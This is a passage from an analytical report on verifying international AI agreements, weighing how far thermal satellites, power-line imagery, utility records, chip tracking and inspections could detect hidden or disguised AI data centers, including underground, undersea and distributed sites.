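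HotSat-2, a thermal satellite belonging to the British company SatVu, can take images by day or night, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). It went into commercial service in June 2026 (SatNews, *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite*, 2026). In December, SatVu released the first images from its next satellite, HotSat-3 (SatNews, *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises*, 2026).

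Each SatVu scene covers 16 square kilometres. Photographing all of Inner Mongolia, the region that contains Huawei's Horinger campus, would take about 74,000 scenes. The satellites are therefore much better suited to checking a suspected site than to searching for one.

### The Rockdale image

In December 2025, SatVu (2025) released a 3.5-metre thermal image of a bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas. The company said that rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards had distinct heat patterns, which showed which parts of the site were active or dormant. SatVu did not name the owner. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Riot Platforms' 700 MW bitcoin mine is in Rockdale.

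SatVu said the image showed "near-real-time activity", but it was about two years old. According to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*, it came from HotSat-1, an earlier satellite whose camera had since failed. HotSat-1 was launched in June 2023 and worked until that December, according to the European Space Agency's *About HotSat-1*.

SatVu did not say in its release when the satellite took the image. The timing matters because bitcoin miners in Texas often switch off their machines when electricity is expensive. A "dormant" building could have been empty, or its owner could have turned off the machines for an hour.

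The release also did not compare the image with metered power. SatVu could have compared images from several nights with the site's electricity use in the same hours to see whether the heat rose and fell with consumption. Without such a test, the image shows that a satellite can distinguish pieces of equipment by their heat, but not that an analyst can estimate power use in megawatts from the image.

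Estimating power would be difficult even with a dated image, because operators often run many fans slowly instead of a few at full speed. A fan's power use rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so two fans at half speed move as much air as one at full speed but use about a quarter of the electricity. A half-full data center could therefore have every chiller running. At Horinger, a night image might confirm which buildings were operating, but it probably could not replace the uncertain occupancy rate Epoch AI used.

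SatVu makes broader claims in its marketing. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), it tells investors that its images can reveal when a data center starts operating, often days or weeks before the owner announces it, and can help check the owner's claims about capacity. The article names no data center where SatVu has done this. SatVu also promises oversight "regardless of weather", although clouds block thermal imaging. A month earlier, Payload noted that SatVu had no satellite in orbit.

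HotSat-2 has since provided some better evidence. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) says the satellite imaged a Cuban refinery on 25 April 2026, two days before the government announced the refinery's first products from domestic crude. SatVu published the image after the announcement, so this was not a prediction. Refineries also have furnaces and other equipment that is much hotter than a chiller, so the method may not work as well for data centers.

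### Can satellites detect the warming around a data center?

In *The data heat island effect*, Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues (2026) studied thousands of data centers using satellite measurements of surface temperature on a 500-metre grid. They excluded sites in dense cities and compared temperatures before and after each data center opened. On average, the surface was about 2°C warmer after opening, and they found a 1°C rise as far as 4.5 kilometres away.

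If waste heat caused that rise, inspectors could use free data to tell when a data center had started running. But Judge (2026) argues in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* that concrete roofs and car parks are enough to explain the rise. Judge works for the Uptime Institute, which advises the data center industry, but Masley's calculations support the argument.

If new buildings and paving cover a tenth of a square on the 500-metre grid and are 20°C warmer than the grass they replaced, the square's average temperature rises by 2°C even if the computers are off. Waste heat has a much smaller effect. Masley calculates that the heat from a 100 MW site, spread over a circle with a radius of 1.6 kilometres, would come to 12.5 watts per square metre if all of it reached the ground. Masley's generous estimate is that 2 to 5 per cent does, which would warm the surface by only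 0.02 to 0.05°C. Most of the data centers in the study were also much smaller than 100 MW, according to Judge.

The temperature rose suddenly around the recorded opening dates, which neither construction nor waste heat explains well. Construction should warm the surface more gradually, and so should waste heat, because operators usually fill a data center over months. Masley admits to having no good explanation, though the recorded dates may be unreliable. Marinoni and colleagues could have tested the two explanations by comparing the data centers with new warehouses of the same size, or by checking whether sites that used more power warmed more. They did neither, so their results do not show that a satellite can detect whether the computers are on.

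Instruments on the ground can detect the heat more directly. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) reports that air downwind of data centers around Phoenix measured up to 4°F (about 2°C) warmer than air upwind. An inspector could repeat these measurements outside a suspected site, but only if the state allowed inspectors to get close.

### What outsiders can see of the electricity supply

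Power lines and substations are visible in sharp satellite images, unless the owner puts them underground or indoors. Analysts can estimate a line's voltage from the size of its pylons and insulators. The most power that a standard three-phase line can carry is roughly:

power = 1.73 × voltage × current in each phase

A power line running at 138,000 volts and 1,000 amps carries about 240 MW, and one at 345,000 volts and 2,000 amps carries about 1,200 MW. The current is harder to estimate than the voltage because it depends partly on the thickness of the wires, which are only a few centimetres across. Utilities often build a second line in case the first fails, so adding the two together could double the estimate. A line's capacity is only an upper limit on the power a site uses.

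Gas turbines on the site reveal more about actual use, because their exhaust, at hundreds of degrees, heats the metal stacks. A turbine that converts 38 per cent of its fuel's energy into electricity releases about 163 MW of heat for every 100 MW it generates. A sharp thermal image could show which stacks were hot, and therefore which turbines were running.

Hot stacks are probably a better guide to power than warm chillers. Turbines waste more fuel at low output, so operators have a reason to run a few at high output rather than many at low output. But the site may take power from the grid, and some turbines may supply other customers. Gas records would help, since generating 100 MW at that efficiency takes about 600,000 cubic metres of gas a day. The pipeline is usually underground, so investigators would need the supplier's meter readings.

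### What only the utility knows

The best measure of a site's electricity use is its meter. A data center that draws 100 MW during the day draws nearly as much at night, while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) therefore suggests searching utility records for high, steady demand. Bitcoin mines and some factories also have steady demand, so the search would only produce a list of sites to check.

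Koopmanschap and Barten list utility cooperation as a requirement for this method. A state hiding a data center could order its utilities to refuse. Other governments would then have to obtain the records by spying, or place a sensor near the power line to measure the current's magnetic field. If the site generates all its own electricity, it would not appear in the grid's records.

Published national electricity statistics are too coarse to reveal a single data center. A site drawing a constant 100 MW would use 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, less than 0.01 per cent of the about 10 trillion that China uses. Local figures would be more useful, especially in a district with little other industry, but the government could withhold or falsify them.

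Smaller sites are harder to pick out even with full access to the records. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a facility with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, which puts it among a fairly small number of large customers. A facility with 100 chips draws about 100 kilowatts, as do many ordinary commercial buildings.

Converting megawatts into a number of chips is uncertain even if the chip type is known. At Koopmanschap and Barten's rate, 100,000 H100s would use about 100 MW. Teague and colleagues estimate about 150 MW because they count more of the other server and network equipment. A meter reading of 150 MW could therefore mean 100,000 H100s or 150,000.

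### Is it running, how large is it, and does it do AI work?

| Evidence | Who can get it | Is the site running? | How large is it? | Does it do AI work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free thermal images | Anyone | Seldom clear | No | No |
| 3.5-metre thermal images at night | SatVu's customers | Often, if the cooling equipment is visible | Only roughly | No |
| Power lines and substations | Anyone who can buy sharp images | No | An upper limit on grid power | No |
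| Heat from gas turbines | SatVu's customers | Probably | A rough estimate of power generated on site | No |
| Hourly meter readings | The utility, or an intelligence agency | Yes | Yes, in megawatts of grid power | A weak clue |
| Power readings many times a second | The operator, or inspectors with access | Yes | Yes | Possibly |

Only very frequent power readings offer much chance of recognising AI work. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, so their power use can rise and fall in step. Bitcoin machines work independently, and their total demand is steadier. But an operator could hide the pattern by using batteries or running pointless calculations during the pauses.

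*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that identifying what chips are doing from measurements such as power use is "likely difficult" if a well-resourced state is trying to deceive inspectors. Temporary access to the code would make this easier, because inspectors could record the power pattern of a known task and compare later readings with it. However, the state would have to let them into a data center they already knew about. The paper's main proposal for locating AI computing is to track chips from the few factories that make them.

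## Could these methods find a data center that is being hidden?

Satellites would probably reveal an undeclared one-gigawatt campus, because few sites are that large or need that much power. They could miss a 10-megawatt hall if its owner disguised it, and they could not show whether an ordinary office building contained a small cluster of chips. Most published proposals for verifying AI agreements therefore depend more on chip records, inspections and human sources.

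Watching a known site is much easier than searching a country for an unknown one. The analyst who followed Khazna's site in Ajman already knew its location, and Epoch AI usually starts from public records. A state with a secret data center would try not to leave such clues. Even sites that nobody is hiding from inspectors are easy to miss. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a search of public data that found more than 500 AI supercomputers, but estimates that they held only 10 to 20 per cent of global AI supercomputer capacity.

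A government could afford images of a whole country. At an assumed $25 per square kilometre, one sharp image of every part of China would cost about $240 million. Free Sentinel-2 images would show most large new buildings, since a 5,000-square-metre building covers about 50 pixels. Deciding which buildings contain AI chips is harder.

### How small a data center could a satellite find?

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how detection becomes harder as a facility shrinks from the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips to 100. The table combines their figures with a count of American industrial sites from *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026), a study of whether electricity records could reveal hidden AI chips.

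| H100s | Power | Cooling equipment | Sites of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | Large arrays of towers or chillers | About 50 American industrial sites average at least 150 MW |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Up to 30,000 data centers, plus many hospitals, hotels and cold stores |
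| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW, and millions of American businesses |

The worldwide counts come from a 2023 estimate that probably left out many Chinese and company-owned data centers. The true numbers are likely higher now.

Cooling equipment can still reveal a data center with 10,000 H100s. The computers would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do. A row of towers is therefore suspicious beside a small building, but not beside a large factory.

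A site with 1,000 H100s needs only the kind of chillers that hospitals and supermarkets use. A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container, and 43 per cent of American commercial buildings have similar air conditioning.

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, largely because of one test. The researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognise data centers, which found every one above 10 MW in the available sample. It missed all four below that size, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may be able to find sites below 10 MW. But the test did not involve owners who were trying to hide their data centers. If owners did try, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape detection, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

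A gigawatt campus would be much harder still to disguise. Parshall assumes that a hidden load would attract attention if it used more than a fifth as much power as the site hiding it. By that rule, a 1 GW campus would need a host site that used at least 5 GW, which is more than the largest aluminium smelters use.

These limits are in megawatts, but an agreement would probably limit computing, and a megawatt supports more computing every year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' performance per watt improves by about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, a 10 MW hall that could run 10,000 H100s could run newer chips equivalent to about 41,000 H100s three years later. It would be no easier to see, because it would need the same amount of cooling equipment.

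### Too many false alarms

Suppose investigators have a list of 5,000 candidate sites, five of which are hidden data centers. Their method flags 90 per cent of hidden data centers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other sites. On average, they would find four or five of the hidden data centers and get about 250 false alarms, so fewer than one in 50 flagged sites would be a hidden data center.

The investigators would not know that there were five to find. If there were none, the method would still flag about 250 sites, and chance could easily move that number up or down by 15. So they could not tell from the total whether anyone was cheating, and somebody would have to check the sites. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in 2026, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. At that rate, visiting all the flagged sites would take about 14 years.

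A second source can make the list much shorter if its errors are unrelated to the first source's. In the table, each source has the same error rates as before unless stated otherwise, and investigators pursue a site only if both sources flag it.

| Evidence | Hidden data centers flagged | False alarms | Share of flagged sites that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 4.5 | 250 | 2% |
| Two sources with unrelated mistakes | 4.1 | 12 | 24% |
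| Two sources, where the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 4.1 | 125 | 3% |
| Two sources with unrelated mistakes, where concealment halves both detection rates | 1.0 | 12 | 7% |

With two independent sources, inspectors could visit every flagged site within a year, even under New START's limit. But independent sources are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining images with electricity records, which they consider independent because a building that looks normal may still use an abnormal amount of power. But a bitcoin mine or a chip factory has both large cooling equipment and steady electricity demand, so both sources could wrongly flag it. Records of AI chip shipments would be a better second source, because a bitcoin mine has little reason to buy those chips.

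Requiring two sources to agree also means that a cheating state can avoid suspicion by evading either one. If concealment halved both detection rates, investigators would have about a one-in-three chance of finding none of the five hidden data centers. Their odds would be worse if one form of concealment defeated both sources, as an underground site with its own power supply might.

### Factories and mines

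A factory can hide a data center's electricity use as well as its appearance. Parshall calculates that a developer would need about 20,000 H100 chips, using 32 MW, to complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in two years. That is about 100 times the computing used for the most powerful models of 2024. About 50 industrial sites in the United States, including refineries, steel mills and semiconductor factories, use enough power to mask such a facility, and a government could inspect all of them.

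Smaller clusters have far more places to hide. Fewer than a thousand American sites could mask 2,048 chips, but about 235,000 could mask 16.

Utilities have found hidden loads of that smaller size. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 sites at the peak, so the theft averaged about 24 kilowatts per site, close to the 26 kilowatts that Parshall gives for a 16-chip cluster with cooling. The utility BC Hydro compared the power entering each part of its network with the power that customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

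This is good evidence that a government can search its own country, but much weaker evidence that outsiders can search another country, since they could not rely on the meter readings. Parshall assumes that the readings are trustworthy and leaves out off-grid sites.

An underground site would hide the building itself. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists this as a way to evade satellites, along with pumping the heat into a large body of water. The paper still calls infrared images "particularly promising" for finding concealed data centers, because heat is difficult to mask. That is too optimistic, since the heat can leave in air or water only slightly warmer than its surroundings.

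Teague and colleagues think a mine would be a more practical hiding place than the seabed, since technicians could reach the computers and construction could pass for ordinary mining. Ground sensors might pick up vibrations from the cooling equipment, but investigators would have to place them near the site, so they could use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country.

### Many small sites

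A developer can also split a training run among several sites that work separately and exchange results from time to time, which is called distributed training. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s split into 20 clusters of 5,000. Each cluster would use about 6 MW, as much as roughly 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide each one, and they argue that a government could easily afford the split even if it made training 30 per cent more expensive.

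The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, has proposed monitoring very small clusters. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would create a coalition led by the United States and China, and would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips to be registered with it. MIRI acknowledges in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) that under this rule a developer could still train a model on thousands of chips in clusters just below the limit. It therefore added a limit on the memory in each unregistered cluster, which it says would nearly double the cost of cheating and mean the developer needed five times as many sites.

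Using more sites also gives inspectors more chances to find one. If inspectors visit sites at random and always recognise a cluster when they see one, the share they have to visit for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one is:

share of sites = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Parshall estimates that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 131 hidden clusters of 16 chips for two years. Over that time, inspectors would have to visit only 2.3 per cent of the 235,000 possible hosts, or about 2,650 a year. For comparison, the American workplace-safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

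A smaller training run is much harder to catch. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need only 13 clusters, which raises the number of visits needed to about 24,000 a year. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, MIRI's draft treaty sets its limit at 10²⁴ operations. At Parshall's rates, two clusters could exceed that in two years, and inspectors would have to visit 78 per cent of the possible hosts for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

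These figures also assume, optimistically, that inspectors recognise every cluster they visit. If they recognised a cluster only half the time, the 131-cluster case would take about twice as many inspections. A small cluster might also be hidden in a very large factory. Parshall estimates that, with such factories added to the list of possible hosts, inspectors would need about 6,700 visits a year for a run of 10²⁶ operations.

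### Hiding computers inside a declared site

Satellites are least useful if a state puts undeclared computers in a data center it has already declared, where cooling towers are expected. An extra 50 MW at a 1 GW campus could run at least 33,000 H100s but would add only 5 per cent to the site's power, far less than the usual error in Epoch AI's estimates from images.

At a declared data center, inspectors would at least know where to look. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests checking the design for hidden rooms during construction, as nuclear inspectors do. Sensors could also measure the chips' power use, and the operator would have to explain if it was much higher than the declared work required. The paper cautions that some of this technology does not yet exist and that its measurements could miss small violations.

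### Could a state put a data center under the sea?

Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could train a model using 100,000 H100 chips on the seabed. The computers would need 150 to 200 MW. At 2 MW per sealed pod, 75 to 100 pods would be needed, and they would occupy 1.7 to 9 hectares. No independently verified underwater pod has reached 2 MW. Microsoft's Project Natick, which ran off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, used 0.24 MW for its 864 servers and had none of the processors that developers use to train large AI models.

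Power and cooling would not be the main difficulties for an undersea data center, because undersea cables already carry gigawatts and seawater can remove the heat. In Microsoft's Project Natick, fewer than 1 per cent of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. But nobody could repair a failed server until Microsoft raised the whole pod.

Large training runs need constant attention. Meta used 16,384 H100s to train its Llama 3 model and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions increase in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would have one every half hour. Technicians can fix some problems remotely, but for others they have to clean an optical cable or unplug a part and put it back. A state could install large amounts of spare equipment instead of making these repairs, but that would cost more and cause long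 delays.

A working underwater data center would be hard to detect. In open coastal water, currents would usually spread the heat so much that the surface would warm by less than 0.3°C, which is within natural variation. In a calm lake, the surface could warm by about 0.7 to 2.4°C, so a data center in sheltered water would be easier to detect.

The site's transformers would also hum, but a listening device would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres to detect the hum. That would usually put the device inside the state's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and other equipment make similar sounds, so investigators would still need sonar images to identify the source.

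Construction would be much easier to notice, and some of the methods used against North Korean smugglers would apply directly. Only about 60 ships lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables that such a site would need. These ships carry AIS, so investigators could look for gaps in their tracks and check satellite images of the area. They could also watch the few shipyards able to build the pods. But these methods would not help if the state laid the cable before monitoring began, or if the work looked like an ordinary commercial project.

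Teague and colleagues conclude that underwater data centers are possible but a less likely form of cheating than underground sites or disguised industrial buildings. That seems right, since an underwater data center would be unreliable and building it would be unusually conspicuous.

### What do verification proposals expect of satellites?

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Six include satellites, and seven include a register of chip locations. The proposals that include satellites differ on how useful satellites would be.

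| Work | What it expects of satellites | Other evidence it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues, 2024 | Can reveal large sites, and perhaps concealed ones by their heat | Whistleblowers, financial and customs records, inspections |
| Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | May miss clusters of 5,000 chips | Tracking chips from the factory, physical inspections |
| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | A supplement that a state could evade | Chip records, monitoring devices, whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence |
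| MIRI, April 2026 | Not among its main defences against distributed training | Gathering existing chips, whistleblowers, inspections at short notice |
| Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026 | Reliable above about 10 MW if nobody hides the site | Tracking chips from the factory, human sources |
| Teague and colleagues, September 2026 | Most useful while a state builds an underwater site | Ship tracking, supply records, underwater sensors |
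| Parshall, November 2026 | Can readily find sites above about 10 MW | Electricity records, random inspections |

Baker and colleagues give the clearest reason to treat satellites as a supplement. For their main methods, they could suggest a plausible defence against every form of cheating they had identified. They could not do this for satellites, because a state could put a data center underground or disguise it as another kind of building.

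They also point out that a state that built underground to evade satellites would need more contractors and other accomplices, any of whom might talk to a foreign government. Satellites can therefore make other methods more effective even when they do not find the site.

Human sources are another area of disagreement. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats secret projects as a separate problem in its catalogue of 28 verification methods. MIRI believes its combination of chip tracking, whistleblowers and inspections makes it "highly unlikely" that a state could keep a distributed training run secret. It argues that such a run would require tens of thousands of small sites, and technicians would have to visit every one.

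Parshall's figures support this for a very large run that stays within MIRI's memory limit, which would need almost 34,000 sites. But a state that added more memory to its chips could complete the same run at about 1,300 sites. A run a tenth of that size would need 131 sites, and one or two people working full-time might be enough to maintain the equipment. Others would have to install it and connect the power, but the secret would be much easier to keep than we would expect from MIRI's argument.

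The number of people needed to develop a model may also fall. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, a rough guide to how many potential whistleblowers a large project once had. They warn that AI systems could take over some of this work, and that a government could limit a secret project to a small group it had vetted and kept under surveillance. Intelligence agencies might still discover such a project. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies.

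### Would chip records solve the problem?

Scher and Thiergart, who are among the more sceptical that secret data centers can be found, say a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips "if they have the chips to begin with". Both optimists and sceptics therefore want to track chips from the factory.

Tracking chips is easier than tracking buildings because few companies make the essential parts. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, and three companies make the specialised memory. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors followed every new chip to a monitored data center, they would have to search only for chips made before the agreement took effect.

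That older stock is already large. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for. That number would limit the size of a hidden data center, but the limit is too high to be reassuring.

Smuggling can leave large gaps in the records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be enough for six sites of 100,000 H100s each.

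Researchers can trace some of these chips. C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, that is about 450 chips. The shipments help show how smugglers work, but they are a tiny part of the trade that Epoch AI estimated.

Smuggled chips may be in ordinary buildings that China would declare under an agreement, even though their owners had a reason to conceal the purchases from the United States. The more serious problem is that nobody could tell from purchase records whether China had declared all the chips. Until tracking begins, manufacturers will keep adding to the stock of chips that inspectors would later have to find.

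### Is a data center easier to find than a ship?

Investigators know to look into a ship when it stops broadcasting or when a satellite image contradicts its signal. A data center broadcasts nothing that they could compare with an image. The closest equivalent is a state's list of declared sites, but a site missing from that list gives investigators no gap in a track or last known position to start from.

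A violation would also be harder to recognize in a photograph. A photograph of hoses between a foreign tanker and a North Korean one is enough to show a sanctions violation. Large buildings with cooling towers are legal and exist in many countries, so investigators would have to establish that the building contained AI chips and that the state had failed to declare them.

A data center takes long enough to build that investigators would have many chances to see it. Even if clouds hid the site on 55 per cent of days, as they did at Nampo in late 2019, a satellite passing daily would still get about 240 clear views during 18 months of construction. Investigators who became suspicious later could look through old images to see when work began and what equipment arrived. The images would help much less if the state reused an existing building.

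Ships also left evidence in other countries. The UN Panel could question foreign fuel suppliers, ship registries and port authorities, and some of them cooperated. A data center stays in one place, and in a closed country the state may control everyone who works there. But it may still need imported chips, transformers or cooling equipment, and foreign suppliers would have records of those sales. For a small data center, these records would probably be more useful than any image of the building.

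The investigators' greatest advantage over those who tracked smuggled fuel is that very few companies can make advanced AI chips, whereas many traders could supply a tanker with diesel. North Korea also burned the fuel soon after receiving it, while a state has to keep chips running for months to train a large model. That gives inspectors time to follow up a missing shipment, provided that somebody recorded where the chips were supposed to go.
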